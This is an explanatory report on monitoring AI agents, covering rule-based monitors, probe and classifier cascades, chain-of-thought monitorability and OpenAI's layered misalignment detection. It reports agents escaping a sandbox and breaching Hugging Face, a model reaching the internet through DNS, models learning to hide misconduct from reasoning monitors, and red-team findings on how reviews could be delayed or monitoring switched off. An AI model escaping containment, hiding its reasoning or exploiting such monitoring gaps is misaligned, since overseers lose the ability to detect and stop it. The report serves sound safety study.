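The models in the audit experiment, which date from 2024 and 2025, had to answer without tools. A judge that could write and run a short program might check the order of events exactly, dividing the work much as TRAC does. Alamdari and colleagues list monitors coded by language models as future work. Newer models may also do better without tools.

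### Predicting and preventing violations

An audit finds the unpaid parcel after it has left. A further version of TRAC tries to stop it. At each step, the program samples several possible continuations from the agent's own model, runs the rules over each, and takes the share that end in a violation as the risk. In the experiments it looked three steps ahead. When the risk passed a threshold, it intervened in one of three ways:

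- Resampling drew five outputs and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- Reminding added the outstanding part of the rule to the prompt, in English, and told the model to double-check.
- Switching took the next action from a second copy of the model, which had instructions to follow the rules and none to complete the task.

The team ran each intervention 40 times in each environment. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three interventions reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. The best-of-three result somewhat overstates the benefit an operator could expect, because an operator has to choose an intervention in advance. The researchers also picked models capable enough to follow instructions but not so capable that violations were rare, so a stronger agent would leave fewer violations to prevent.

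Prediction also takes a lot of computation. If the program sampled ten continuations of three steps each, every real step could require 30 extra outputs from the model. The samples don't account for new input that arrives in the meantime. Prediction therefore suits an agent working through a plan better than one talking to a customer, whose next message may lead it to break the rule.

### Simpler rules and learned probabilities

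*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a simpler rule language. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. The other responses are to stop the agent, run a fixed action, or make the language model re-examine its plan. AgentSpec has no built-in terms for time, so for a rule about the order of events, someone must write code that searches the agent's history.

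The checks took 2.8 milliseconds on average for an agent that writes and runs code, whose whole tasks took about 25 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds for a simulated household robot, whose tasks took about 10 seconds. These figures exclude the wait for a person to confirm an action or for a language model to reconsider it.

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions in a test of 750 risky instructions from 25 categories. The paper's counts show that the agent tried to run code in 422 cases and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share passes 90% only after leaving out two categories in which the researchers found that the code didn't contain the fault in question. They also judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one in six flags was a false alarm.

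In the household test, hazardous actions fell to zero in the nine categories that had any, from as high as 79% for breaking and dropping things, and stayed at zero in the tenth. The share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the vehicle obeyed the law every time. But the researchers had written the code rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, and adopted the driving rules from earlier work on those scenarios. The results therefore show that the language can express the rules and that the software enforces them, but they are much weaker evidence of protection against hazards nobody had thought of.

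TRAC and AgentSpec can both check an action against a rule before it takes effect, but that is too late for some hazards, such as a collision when the car can no longer brake in time. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the danger earlier, from the agent's past behavior. Experts choose the features that matter, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The software then counts how often past runs moved from one combination of features to another, and uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one.

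Suppose that in each minute a robot is away from a lit stove, there is a 70% chance that it returns, a 20% chance that it stays away and a 10% chance that a fire starts. If returning ends the danger, the chance that a fire eventually starts is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%. An operator who required a 90% chance of safety would therefore get a warning as soon as the robot left the kitchen.

In driving tests, ProbGuard gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation at a threshold that produced no false alarms, though typical warnings may be much shorter. In household tests, prompting the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Halting the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but it completed fewer tasks. ProbGuard estimates its probabilities from the agent's past runs, so a vendor's update could make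 them wrong even if the rules stay the same.

| | TRAC | AgentSpec | ProbGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator supplies | Rules about the order of events, and the events to label | Triggers, conditions and responses | Unsafe states, relevant features and records of past runs |
| When it can intervene | When sampled continuations suggest a violation | Before an action, after a change of state, or at the end of a task | When the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold |
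| Reported overhead | None reported; a language-model labeller adds model calls | 1–3 milliseconds per check | Under 50 milliseconds in household tests, about 100 in driving |
| Test setting | Simulated deliveries, cooking and science tasks | Risky code, household hazards, driving scenarios | Household hazards, driving scenarios |

### Who writes the rules

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith's *Auditing, Monitoring, and Intervention for Compliance of Advanced AI Systems*, an earlier workshop version of the TRAC work, aimed the method at small and medium-sized businesses, many of which have little AI expertise. Few of them employ anyone who can write temporal logic, so the natural solution is to have a language model translate their policies into it. The tests of AgentSpec show how this can go wrong.

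Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from short descriptions and examples. On cases the model had not seen, its rules caught 87% of the risky code. For the household robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but elsewhere it describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped. If the recall figure is right, the rules missed about 29% of hazards. In the driving test, the rules prevented five of the eight violations.

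Many of the faults came from vague requirements. Given "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", the model produced a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. One of its driving rules limited speed in fog or rain only in the fast lane. Another made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the handwritten rule adjusted the following and overtaking distances.

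*Compliance as a Trust Metric* proposes a similar translation for legal and organisational policies. A language model translates the policies into Prolog, a logic-based programming language, and an auditing program then checks logs against the translated rules and calculates a compliance score. A mistranslated policy would distort every score that depended on it, so someone who understands the original policy needs to check the translation, ideally using test cases that comply with the policy and others that violate it.

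Some researchers would rather build the rules into the process than watch for violations. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, call this compliance by construction. Their example is drug manufacturing, where a contaminated raw material sets off a fixed sequence of classification, investigation, correction and approval. A formal model of that process would determine which actions are available at each moment, and the language model would only carry them out. It could not skip an approval because the next step would be unavailable until the approval was given. Similarly, the retailer could withhold the payment tool from its agent until a program had confirmed the purchase date.

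The argument for this design is that in a regulated industry, a violation counts against the company even if a monitor catches it. Rombach and colleagues expect to keep monitors alongside the design, and they present no experiments. When the process requires a severity rating for a contamination, a program can check that the rating is "minor", "major" or "critical", and that "critical" leads to a report to the regulator, but it can't check whether a "minor" rating is correct.

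### Duties that resist formal statement

Critics can object that many of the most important duties can't be written as formulas. Fairness, for example, depends on rates across thousands of conversations, while an LTL rule checks the order of events in one record. The statistical tests for monitoring constraints suit fairness better.

Other duties seem to fit formal rules but leave the difficult judgement to the labeller. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of an agent that must warmly greet the customer and state its identification number before any further conversation. The logic can check the order, but the labeller has to decide whether the greeting was warm. With a duty of adequate care, reasonable people may disagree about the correct label. The soundness theorem is then of little use, because nobody can say what a perfect labeller would answer.

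Alamdari and colleagues largely accept this. They claim only that one class of duties suits LTL, and they warn of the "formalism trap", in which a formula misses much of the social idea it is meant to express. They acknowledge that the choice of what to formalise reflects somebody's interests, and that overconfidence in monitoring could lead companies to release unsafe systems. They see TRAC as one tool to be used alongside the institutions that auditing needs. They also cite work arguing that audits need explicit, verifiable criteria instead of vague judgements that a system is "fair" or "safe".

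Some professions have already turned part of their duty of care into steps that a program can check. *LogiDebrief* describes a system used in Nashville to review emergency calls. A language model identifies the kind of incident the caller reported, and the system then checks the call against procedural guidelines written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can also express measured quantities and times. The system reviews the work of call-takers rather than an AI agent, but it divides the task between a language model and formal rules as hybrid monitors for agents do. A call-taker could still ask every required question in the right order and fail to notice that the caller was too frightened to answer truthfully.

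## Experiments that combine cheap screening with costlier review

Formal rules suit duties that can be written as a sequence of events. They are of little use against a user who asks a chatbot for help breaking into a hospital's network, because the request could take any form and most questions about network security are innocent. A language model can judge such a conversation, but running one on all traffic is expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that a monitor as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of a service. AI developers have therefore turned to cascades, in which a cheap screen checks all traffic and a costlier reviewer checks only what the screen flags.

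### Why rare harms need a second stage

Suppose a chatbot handles a million interactions, 10 of which are harmful. The screen has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and the reviewer has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interactions | 10 | 999,990 | |
| Flagged by the screen | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by the reviewer as well | about 8.6 | about 10 | 46% |

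The screen flags only one in a thousand harmless interactions, yet 99% of its alerts are false. The reviewer raises the share of correct alerts from 1% to 46% while reading only 0.1% of the traffic. A person spending two minutes on each remaining alert would need about 37 minutes, compared with 34 hours for all the screen's alerts.

The 46% figure holds only if the reviewer's false alarms are independent of the screen's. But the reviewer sees about 1,000 harmless cases that already looked suspicious, such as a nursing student's questions about fatal doses. If it wrongly flags 30% of them, 300 false alerts remain and precision falls to about 3%. The reviewer's false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic could still be 1% or lower, so an operator has to measure that rate on cases the screen has flagged.

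Shared misses do less damage in a cascade. Suppose the screen catches 90% of harmful cases and the reviewer would catch 95%. If their errors are independent, the two stages together catch 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. If the reviewer misses only cases that the screen also misses, they catch 90%. The cascade's recall can't exceed the screen's, because the reviewer sees only the cases the screen flags.

### Probes, text classifiers and reviewing models

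The cheapest screen is an activation probe. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. A simple probe turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, engineers run labelled examples through the model, record the activations, and adjust w and b, but not the model, until the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

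A probe can score every token, so engineers have to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose a harmful request of 50 tokens, each with a raw score of +5 (before σ), sits inside 900,000 tokens of program code that each score −2. The average is almost −2, so the probe misses the request. Taking the highest score would catch it, but would also give every harmless token a chance to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored high by accident, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have about a 59% chance of causing a false alarm.

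In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compromise by averaging the raw scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training. If one stray score of +10 appears among fifteen scores of −2, the average is −1.25, which still counts as harmless.

They also changed how the probe learns from its mistakes. The training labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe must give scores while the model is still writing. If two conversations share the same harmless opening and only one later turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each position t by

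weight_t = exp(z_t / τ) / sum of exp(z / τ) over all positions

where z is the averaged raw score and τ is a setting that controls how sharply the weights differ. Positions that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can give the opening a low score without penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which is appropriate because a single flag can cut off the rest of an answer.

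A text classifier is a separate language model, usually a small one, trained to score text for a particular kind of harm. It needs only the text, so it can monitor a model whose internals are inaccessible. But it has to process every token itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 46 layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a classifier with 4 billion parameters (learned numbers) needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

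A reviewing model is a general-purpose language model given written instructions for judging cases. It needs no special training, and staff can change the policy by editing the instructions. It can also take context into account, such as whether a request to attack a server comes from someone testing their own. As with any automated judge, its judgments need to be checked against human labels.

| | Activation probe | Text classifier | Reviewing model |
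|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The monitored model's activations | Text only | Text, plus actions or written reasoning where available |
| Extra computing | Almost none | A smaller model's run over the text | Up to that of the monitored model, or more |
| Delay | Score available as the model processes each token | Short, and can run while the model writes | Longest, especially if it reasons before deciding |
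| To change what it detects | New labelled examples and retraining | New labelled examples and retraining | New instructions |

The retailer that rents the model behind its refund agent could use a text classifier or a reviewing model, but normally only the vendor could run a probe.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested how much accuracy is lost by using a probe to save compute. They trained the probe to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The probe used activations from layer 31 of 80 in the openly available Llama-3.3-70B, and the researchers tested it on six existing datasets that differed from the training examples.

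At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. On a broader measure covering all thresholds, the probe roughly matched medium-sized language-model monitors while using about a millionth of the computation. In one case, it mistakenly flagged a message about a person who had used an emergency exit to collect a food delivery. When the researchers removed the word "emergency", the probe classified the message correctly.

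Half of the test cases were high-stakes, so a much smaller share of alerts would be correct where harms are rare. With 10 harmful cases in a million interactions, 43% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would give about 4 true alerts and 10,000 false ones. McKenzie and colleagues recognise that neither the probe nor most of the language models could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest accepting a false-alarm rate as high as 20–40% at the screening stage to gain recall. The reviewer would then read at least a fifth of all traffic.

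Their own cascade sends the cases with probe scores closest to the median to a reviewer, then averages the probe's and reviewer's scores. One version matched a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model while running that model on only 40% of cases. Adding the probe to the strongest reviewer didn't improve on that reviewer's best result, but achieved comparable results with much less computing.

Sending the cases with probe scores nearest the median to the reviewer makes sense when half the cases are high-stakes, because the uncertain ones then lie near the middle. In traffic with 10 harmful cases per million, the median interaction is ordinary. A reviewer that received the middle 10% would see ordinary requests, such as those for recipes or holiday plans, and the probe alone would assess the suspicious cases. An operator would need to send the highest-scoring cases to the reviewer instead.

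The team also removed ambiguous cases before testing, but real traffic would include them, and they are where a reviewer is most useful. The team used GPT-4o for both the training data and the test labels. Human annotators largely agreed with GPT-4o on the cases they checked.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes mostly on short prompts because training one on very long prompts cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on other kinds of traffic, including harmless coding requests padded to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The selected probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest one.

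| | Probe, average of all tokens | Attention probe | Attention probe, highest tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, innocent security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 17.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
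| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, conversations of several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 2.7% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did well on short prompts but missed 87.9% of the attacks hidden in long ones. When the researchers used its highest token scores instead of a weighted average, it caught all of those attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe largely avoided both problems but still missed about a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns.

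Kramár and colleagues ranked the methods by a single error figure that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest error, at 2.04%, and the selected probe scored 2.64% at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The paper states in one place that another probe outperformed all the language models, but its table lists that probe at 2.50%, worse than both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that cared more about missed attacks than false alarms might rank the methods differently.

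The cascade uses the probe's verdict when the probe's score is very high or very low, and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of cases sent to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The evidence that the cascade costs much less than Flash is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate, which is weak because the error bars are wide and most of them overlap.

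These findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. The published error rates, however, come from prepared datasets. Some contain stored samples of real traffic with personal information removed, but the long prompts and multi-turn conversations are synthetic.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published results from two generations of a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier one, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one text classifier for users' prompts and another for the model's answers. In a test on 5,000 stored conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

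Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless on their own. This version used 50% more compute, so they put a smaller text classifier in front of it as a screen, and later replaced that screen with a probe.

If running the reviewer on all traffic costs 1 unit, screening with the small text classifier costs about 0.33 and reviewing the roughly 10% of traffic it passes on costs about 0.10, for a total of 0.43. Screening accounts for more than three-quarters of that total. The probe costs almost nothing to run and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so using it instead cuts the total from 0.43 to about 0.055, which is consistent with the eightfold reduction the paper reports.

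The probe also takes part in the final decision. When its score passes a threshold, the system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

using the raw scores of both. Averaging helps if the two make different mistakes. On test conversations from people trying to extract dangerous information, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than the scores of two text classifiers did with each other, even though the probe had learned from labels produced by a text classifier. This is encouraging for recall. It doesn't establish that their false alarms on ordinary traffic are independent, which matters more for precision when harm is rare. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifiers did.

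Cunningham and colleagues then ran the full system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, meaning the system did not affect what users saw. The probe sent about 5.5% of all traffic to the reviewer, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

These two numbers are not enough to calculate precision or recall. Precision could be at most 2% if only 10 of the million queries were harmful, but as high as 80% if 400 were. The shadow deployment shows that the system uses little enough compute to run on all traffic and would refuse few requests, but it does not show how many harmful requests the system missed.

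The 0.05% is about a third lower than the previous generation's 0.073% in the paper's table of production results. The paper also contrasts it with the 0.38% from the 2025 study, which suggests a reduction of almost nine-tenths. Two intermediate versions did better than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The clearest gain is in computing, since the final system needs 3.5% as much as the previous generation.

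To test recall, Anthropic paid people to try to get dangerous answers past the system. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. At the earlier rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be partly luck.

The four studies used different harms, tests and definitions, so a reader should not rank the systems by the figures below.

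| | Recall | False alarms or flags | Computing cost | Evidence from real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | 43% | 1% false alarms | About a millionth of a medium-sized language-model monitor | None; existing datasets |
| Kramár and colleagues, selected probe | 91% on short attacks, 74% on conversations of several turns | 0.7% on ordinary short prompts | Less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model monitor | Stored samples; findings informed deployment in Gemini |
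| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Tested with attempts to get past it | Refusals up 0.38 points | 23.7% on top of the model's own cost | 5,000 stored conversations |
| Cunningham and colleagues | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of queries flagged | 3.5% of the previous generation's | One month of live traffic in shadow mode |

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

A reviewer can judge a model's actions better if it can also read the model's reasoning. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Suppose the retailer's agent approves a refund after 45 days. In its reasoning, the agent might mention a 60-day return period, which suggests it used the outdated policy file, or it might mention that the customer has threatened to post a bad review. The payment would be the same in both cases, so a monitor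 with access only to actions could not tell them apart.

OpenAI's researchers measured the value of this extra information in a 2025 study, *Monitoring Monitorability*. The version of their test suite that OpenAI used in 2026 contains three kinds of task. In the first, the researchers change the model's environment, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to determine whether the change affected the answer. In the second, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took to solve a problem. In the third, it has to determine whether the output has a property that the researchers can check, such as containing code that cheats on its tests.

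They scored each monitor by multiplying recall by the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that flagged half of all cases at random would score 0.25. Monitors given only the reasoning scored much higher than monitors given only actions and final answers. Scores also tended to rise as models wrote longer reasoning.

The metric is a poor guide to performance on rare harms. A monitor with 90% recall scores 0.90 if its false-alarm rate is 0.1% and 0.86 if the rate is 5%. In a million interactions, however, the first rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms and the second about 50,000. The results are good evidence that reasoning contains useful information, but they don't show that a monitor could read all of a company's traffic without overwhelming its staff.

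In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, reported that this kind of monitoring had become less reliable. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at similar lengths of reasoning or output, using Sol as the monitor. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths. So did monitors that saw everything, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in production. Monitors that saw only actions did better.

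OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning. Astra wrote little or nothing before acting more often than earlier models did, and it can complete many more tasks without written reasoning. When it wrote at length, most of the decline disappeared, though not in every test. In one set of health questions, a change the researchers made shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning did not appear to depend on that change. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to.

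The better results from actions reflect a real improvement in two tests, where Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In two others, however, OpenAI attributed the difference mostly to the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

A model can become harder to monitor without behaving worse. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions, which the company gives as its reason for releasing the model. But when the written reasoning is missing, a low number of alerts is harder to interpret. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring. A probe works without written reasoning, but engineers must decide in advance what it should detect and find examples to train it on.

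All these results come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. OpenAI has released part of the test suite and the code for the metric, leaving out some tests that use private or restricted data. Outsiders may also lack access to the models' reasoning. Apollo Research, a company that tested Astra before its release, could see Astra's reasoning for two of the three days but had no access to Sol's.

### What a cascade can lose

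In a cascade, harmful cases that the screen misses never reach the reviewer. In Anthropic's system, about 94.5% of traffic goes through the probe alone. In the example with 10 harmful interactions, the screen misses one. Staff who judged the cascade by the reviewer's results would conclude that it catches 95% of harmful cases, when the true figure is 85.5%.

The usual remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged traffic as well, but this helps little when harms are very rare. If the screen missed one case in a million interactions, reviewing 10,000 of them would give about a 1% chance of finding it. If reviewers found nothing, there could still be as many as 300 missed cases per million, at the 95% confidence level.

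Sampling more heavily just below the threshold would improve the odds of finding the missed case. If it were among the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged interactions, reviewing a random 10,000 of those would have a one in five chance of finding it. But some misses get very low scores, like the harmful request buried in 900,000 tokens of code, so the operator should keep part of the sample fully random. Staff could also plant known harmful examples in the traffic and count how many reach the reviewer. This measures recall directly, but only for the kinds of harm they planted.

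Lowering the screen's threshold reduces misses but sends the reviewer more harmless cases. Suppose the screen passed on 5.5% of traffic and caught 99% of harmful cases. A reviewer with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would then produce about 9 true alerts and 550 false ones, for a precision of under 2%. Restoring precision to 46% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% on cases that already look suspicious. The best threshold depends on how much harm a miss does and on the operator's budget for review, so it may differ between kinds of harm.

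Thresholds that work on test data may also fail after the traffic drifts. At the same threshold, the attention probe in Kramár and colleagues' experiment had 90% recall on short prompts but only 12% on long ones. A company could cause a similar shift by letting customers upload whole code repositories. An increase in false alarms is easier to notice. If the false alarm rate on the new traffic rose from 0.1% to 44%, the reviewer's queue would become 440 times as long, and the operator would have to pay for the extra reviews or leave most alerts unread.

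A fall in recall barely changes the number of alerts, so an operator who watched only the length of the queue would not notice it. In the example, a screen with 90% recall raises about 1,009 alerts. At 12% recall it would raise about 1,001, and chance variation would easily hide the difference.

An update to the monitored model can cause the same problem even if users behave as before. A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, so engineers need to retest the probe after each update and probably retrain it. A text classifier is less affected because it doesn't depend on the model's internals, but it may still perform worse if the new model writes differently.

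Retraining a probe on recent traffic can help. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting noticeably improved their probe, and that with more examples it outperformed the best language-model monitor. But half of those examples were high-stakes. At 10 harmful interactions per million, a company would need about 1.6 million interactions to collect 16 harmful examples, even if it caught every harmful interaction.

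## Observations of monitoring in live operation

Most published error rates for cascades come from prepared datasets. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a cascade that runs on the live activity of the company's most capable models. The cascade checks for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the company intends, such as deceiving a user, acting without permission or manipulating an evaluation.

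OpenAI expanded the system after an incident in July 2026, when agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model working under reduced safeguards. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a detailed Spanish-language account, the company had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those tests. With the monitors off, a more accurate detector would have made no difference.

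### From probes to people

The system has four automated layers, and each costs more computing per case than the one before it.

| Layer | What it uses | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's internal activations |
| 1 | A reviewing model | The agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use |
| 2 | Investigating agents, one for security and one for alignment | The agent's full history, with the option of running code in isolation |
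| 3 | Automated investigation, for sensitive workloads only | The transcript alongside network logs, system data and past incidents |

The security investigator looks for events that may need someone to step in, such as an escape from an isolated environment. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. If a workload skips Layer 3, the security investigator in Layer 2 can alert staff directly.

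Layer 3 adds a different kind of evidence. A transcript records what the agent wrote and which tools it called, while a network log records where its computer actually sent data. If an agent reports that it only ran some tests, but the log shows thousands of connections to an outside server, the investigator has grounds to alert someone. An agent could still defeat this check if it also altered the logs.

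OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible, accepting more false alarms. It is still evaluating whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. If the probes miss 20 brief incidents, the sample would include one on average, but there is about a 36% chance that it would include none (0.95²⁰). Sampling works better against misbehaviour that lasts. If an agent misbehaves over 60 stretches of activity, and the system samples each one separately, there is about a 95% chance that the reviewing model reads at least one. Sampling can't reveal a kind of misbehaviour that both the probes and the reviewing model miss.

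Some of the most sensitive activity bypasses the probes. NDTV Profit reports that frontier reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards the newest models for successful results) and employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the reviewing model because of the probes' sensitivity. Perhaps the probes would flag so much of this traffic that screening it would save little. Reviewing all of it costs more, but no case can be missed at the probe stage.

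### How long an agent can work unchecked

The reviewer runs on both kinds of traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context window (the text it can take into account at once). The second trigger matters because an agent may work for hours within one turn.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise by one employee each from METR and Redwood Research. They examined OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, not the changes then in progress. Diario TI summarises several of their findings. The old monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could delay review indefinitely. The system also failed to review the summarising events, which may have left about 10% of the Codex traffic it was meant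 to cover unchecked between May and July. Two settings controlled by the user's software could also turn off monitoring for new agents.

These faults are in the infrastructure around the monitor, and testing the reviewing model on stored transcripts would not have found them. OpenAI said it had fixed most of them and was still working on one. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

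OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. A problem that began just after one check could go undetected for nearly 30 minutes, and high-priority alerts typically reach staff within another 15. Staff might therefore not learn of the problem for about 45 minutes, plus the time the automated reviews take. That is quick enough to interrupt an intrusion that unfolds over a day, but much too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database.

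The system doesn't hold each action for a reviewer's approval, partly because of how models learn. If training penalises a model whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. OpenAI reports having observed this effect. The company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training example triggers a monitor, and keeps the example. Monitoring also runs alongside training without interrupting it. This approach keeps the reasoning useful as evidence, but it also lets some harmful actions take effect before anyone has reviewed them.

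### Which activity it covers, and who gets the alert

For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the system covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools. It also covers all internal Codex traffic, and most workloads of other models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Coverage of customers is narrower. A version of the system monitors how models use tools for customers, but only when the models have passed OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity risk. For software developers, it covers requests with tools made through the Responses API but not those made through Chat Completions, another programming interface. Agreements not to retain customers' data still apply, which can leave the monitor with less context. A business such as the retailer could therefore fall outside the system because of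 the model it rents or the interface its engineers chose.

OpenAI also responds differently to customers' flagged cases, which it doesn't routinely pass to its own human reviewers. The system can pause a conversation and show the user why, and a business can have alerts sent to its own security team. This limits how many private conversations OpenAI's staff read, but it leaves the follow-up to customers, who may not have a security team. It also means OpenAI probably learns less about false alarms and misses in customers' use than in its own.

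Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for all workloads. Alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour, but alerts from other traffic can do so only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex use. OpenAI can automatically pause some workloads after a critical alert, and it is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed such an alert within 30 minutes.

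These restrictions are the most informative public evidence about the system's precision. According to Diario TI, OpenAI published no numerical detection rates. Engineers deciding whether to copy the design would find the number of alerts per day and the share that turn out to be real more useful than the diagram of the layers.

### The replay and the September escape

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded behaviour from the July incident with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to stop the agents. No outside group has published a check of the result.

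Engineers can learn a lot from a replay, such as whether a signal in the data reaches the right team, but it is weak evidence that the monitors will catch the next incident. OpenAI had already studied this incident when it expanded the system, so the replay could not test whether the monitors recognise an attack that nobody has described to them. The replay also covered only one incident, and catching one out of one is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a recall as low as 5%. Replaying an attack also does not measure false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would have passed.

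The replay result also depends on someone responding to the alert. The July agents were taking part in an evaluation, and under the current rules an alert about an evaluation pages staff only during working hours. If the alert came at six on a Friday evening and the system didn't pause the work automatically, staff might not see it until nine on Monday morning. That 63-hour delay would make a 30-hour head start useless.

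In a prospective test, the company would first freeze the monitors and their thresholds. People who hadn't worked on the monitors would then design new attacks and mix them with ordinary activity at random times, including nights and weekends. The company would count the attacks caught and missed, the false alerts, and the minutes until a person acted.

During a training run in September 2026, a model used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have had no access. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today notes that the team could investigate while the model was still training. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its frontier models while it strengthened the isolation.

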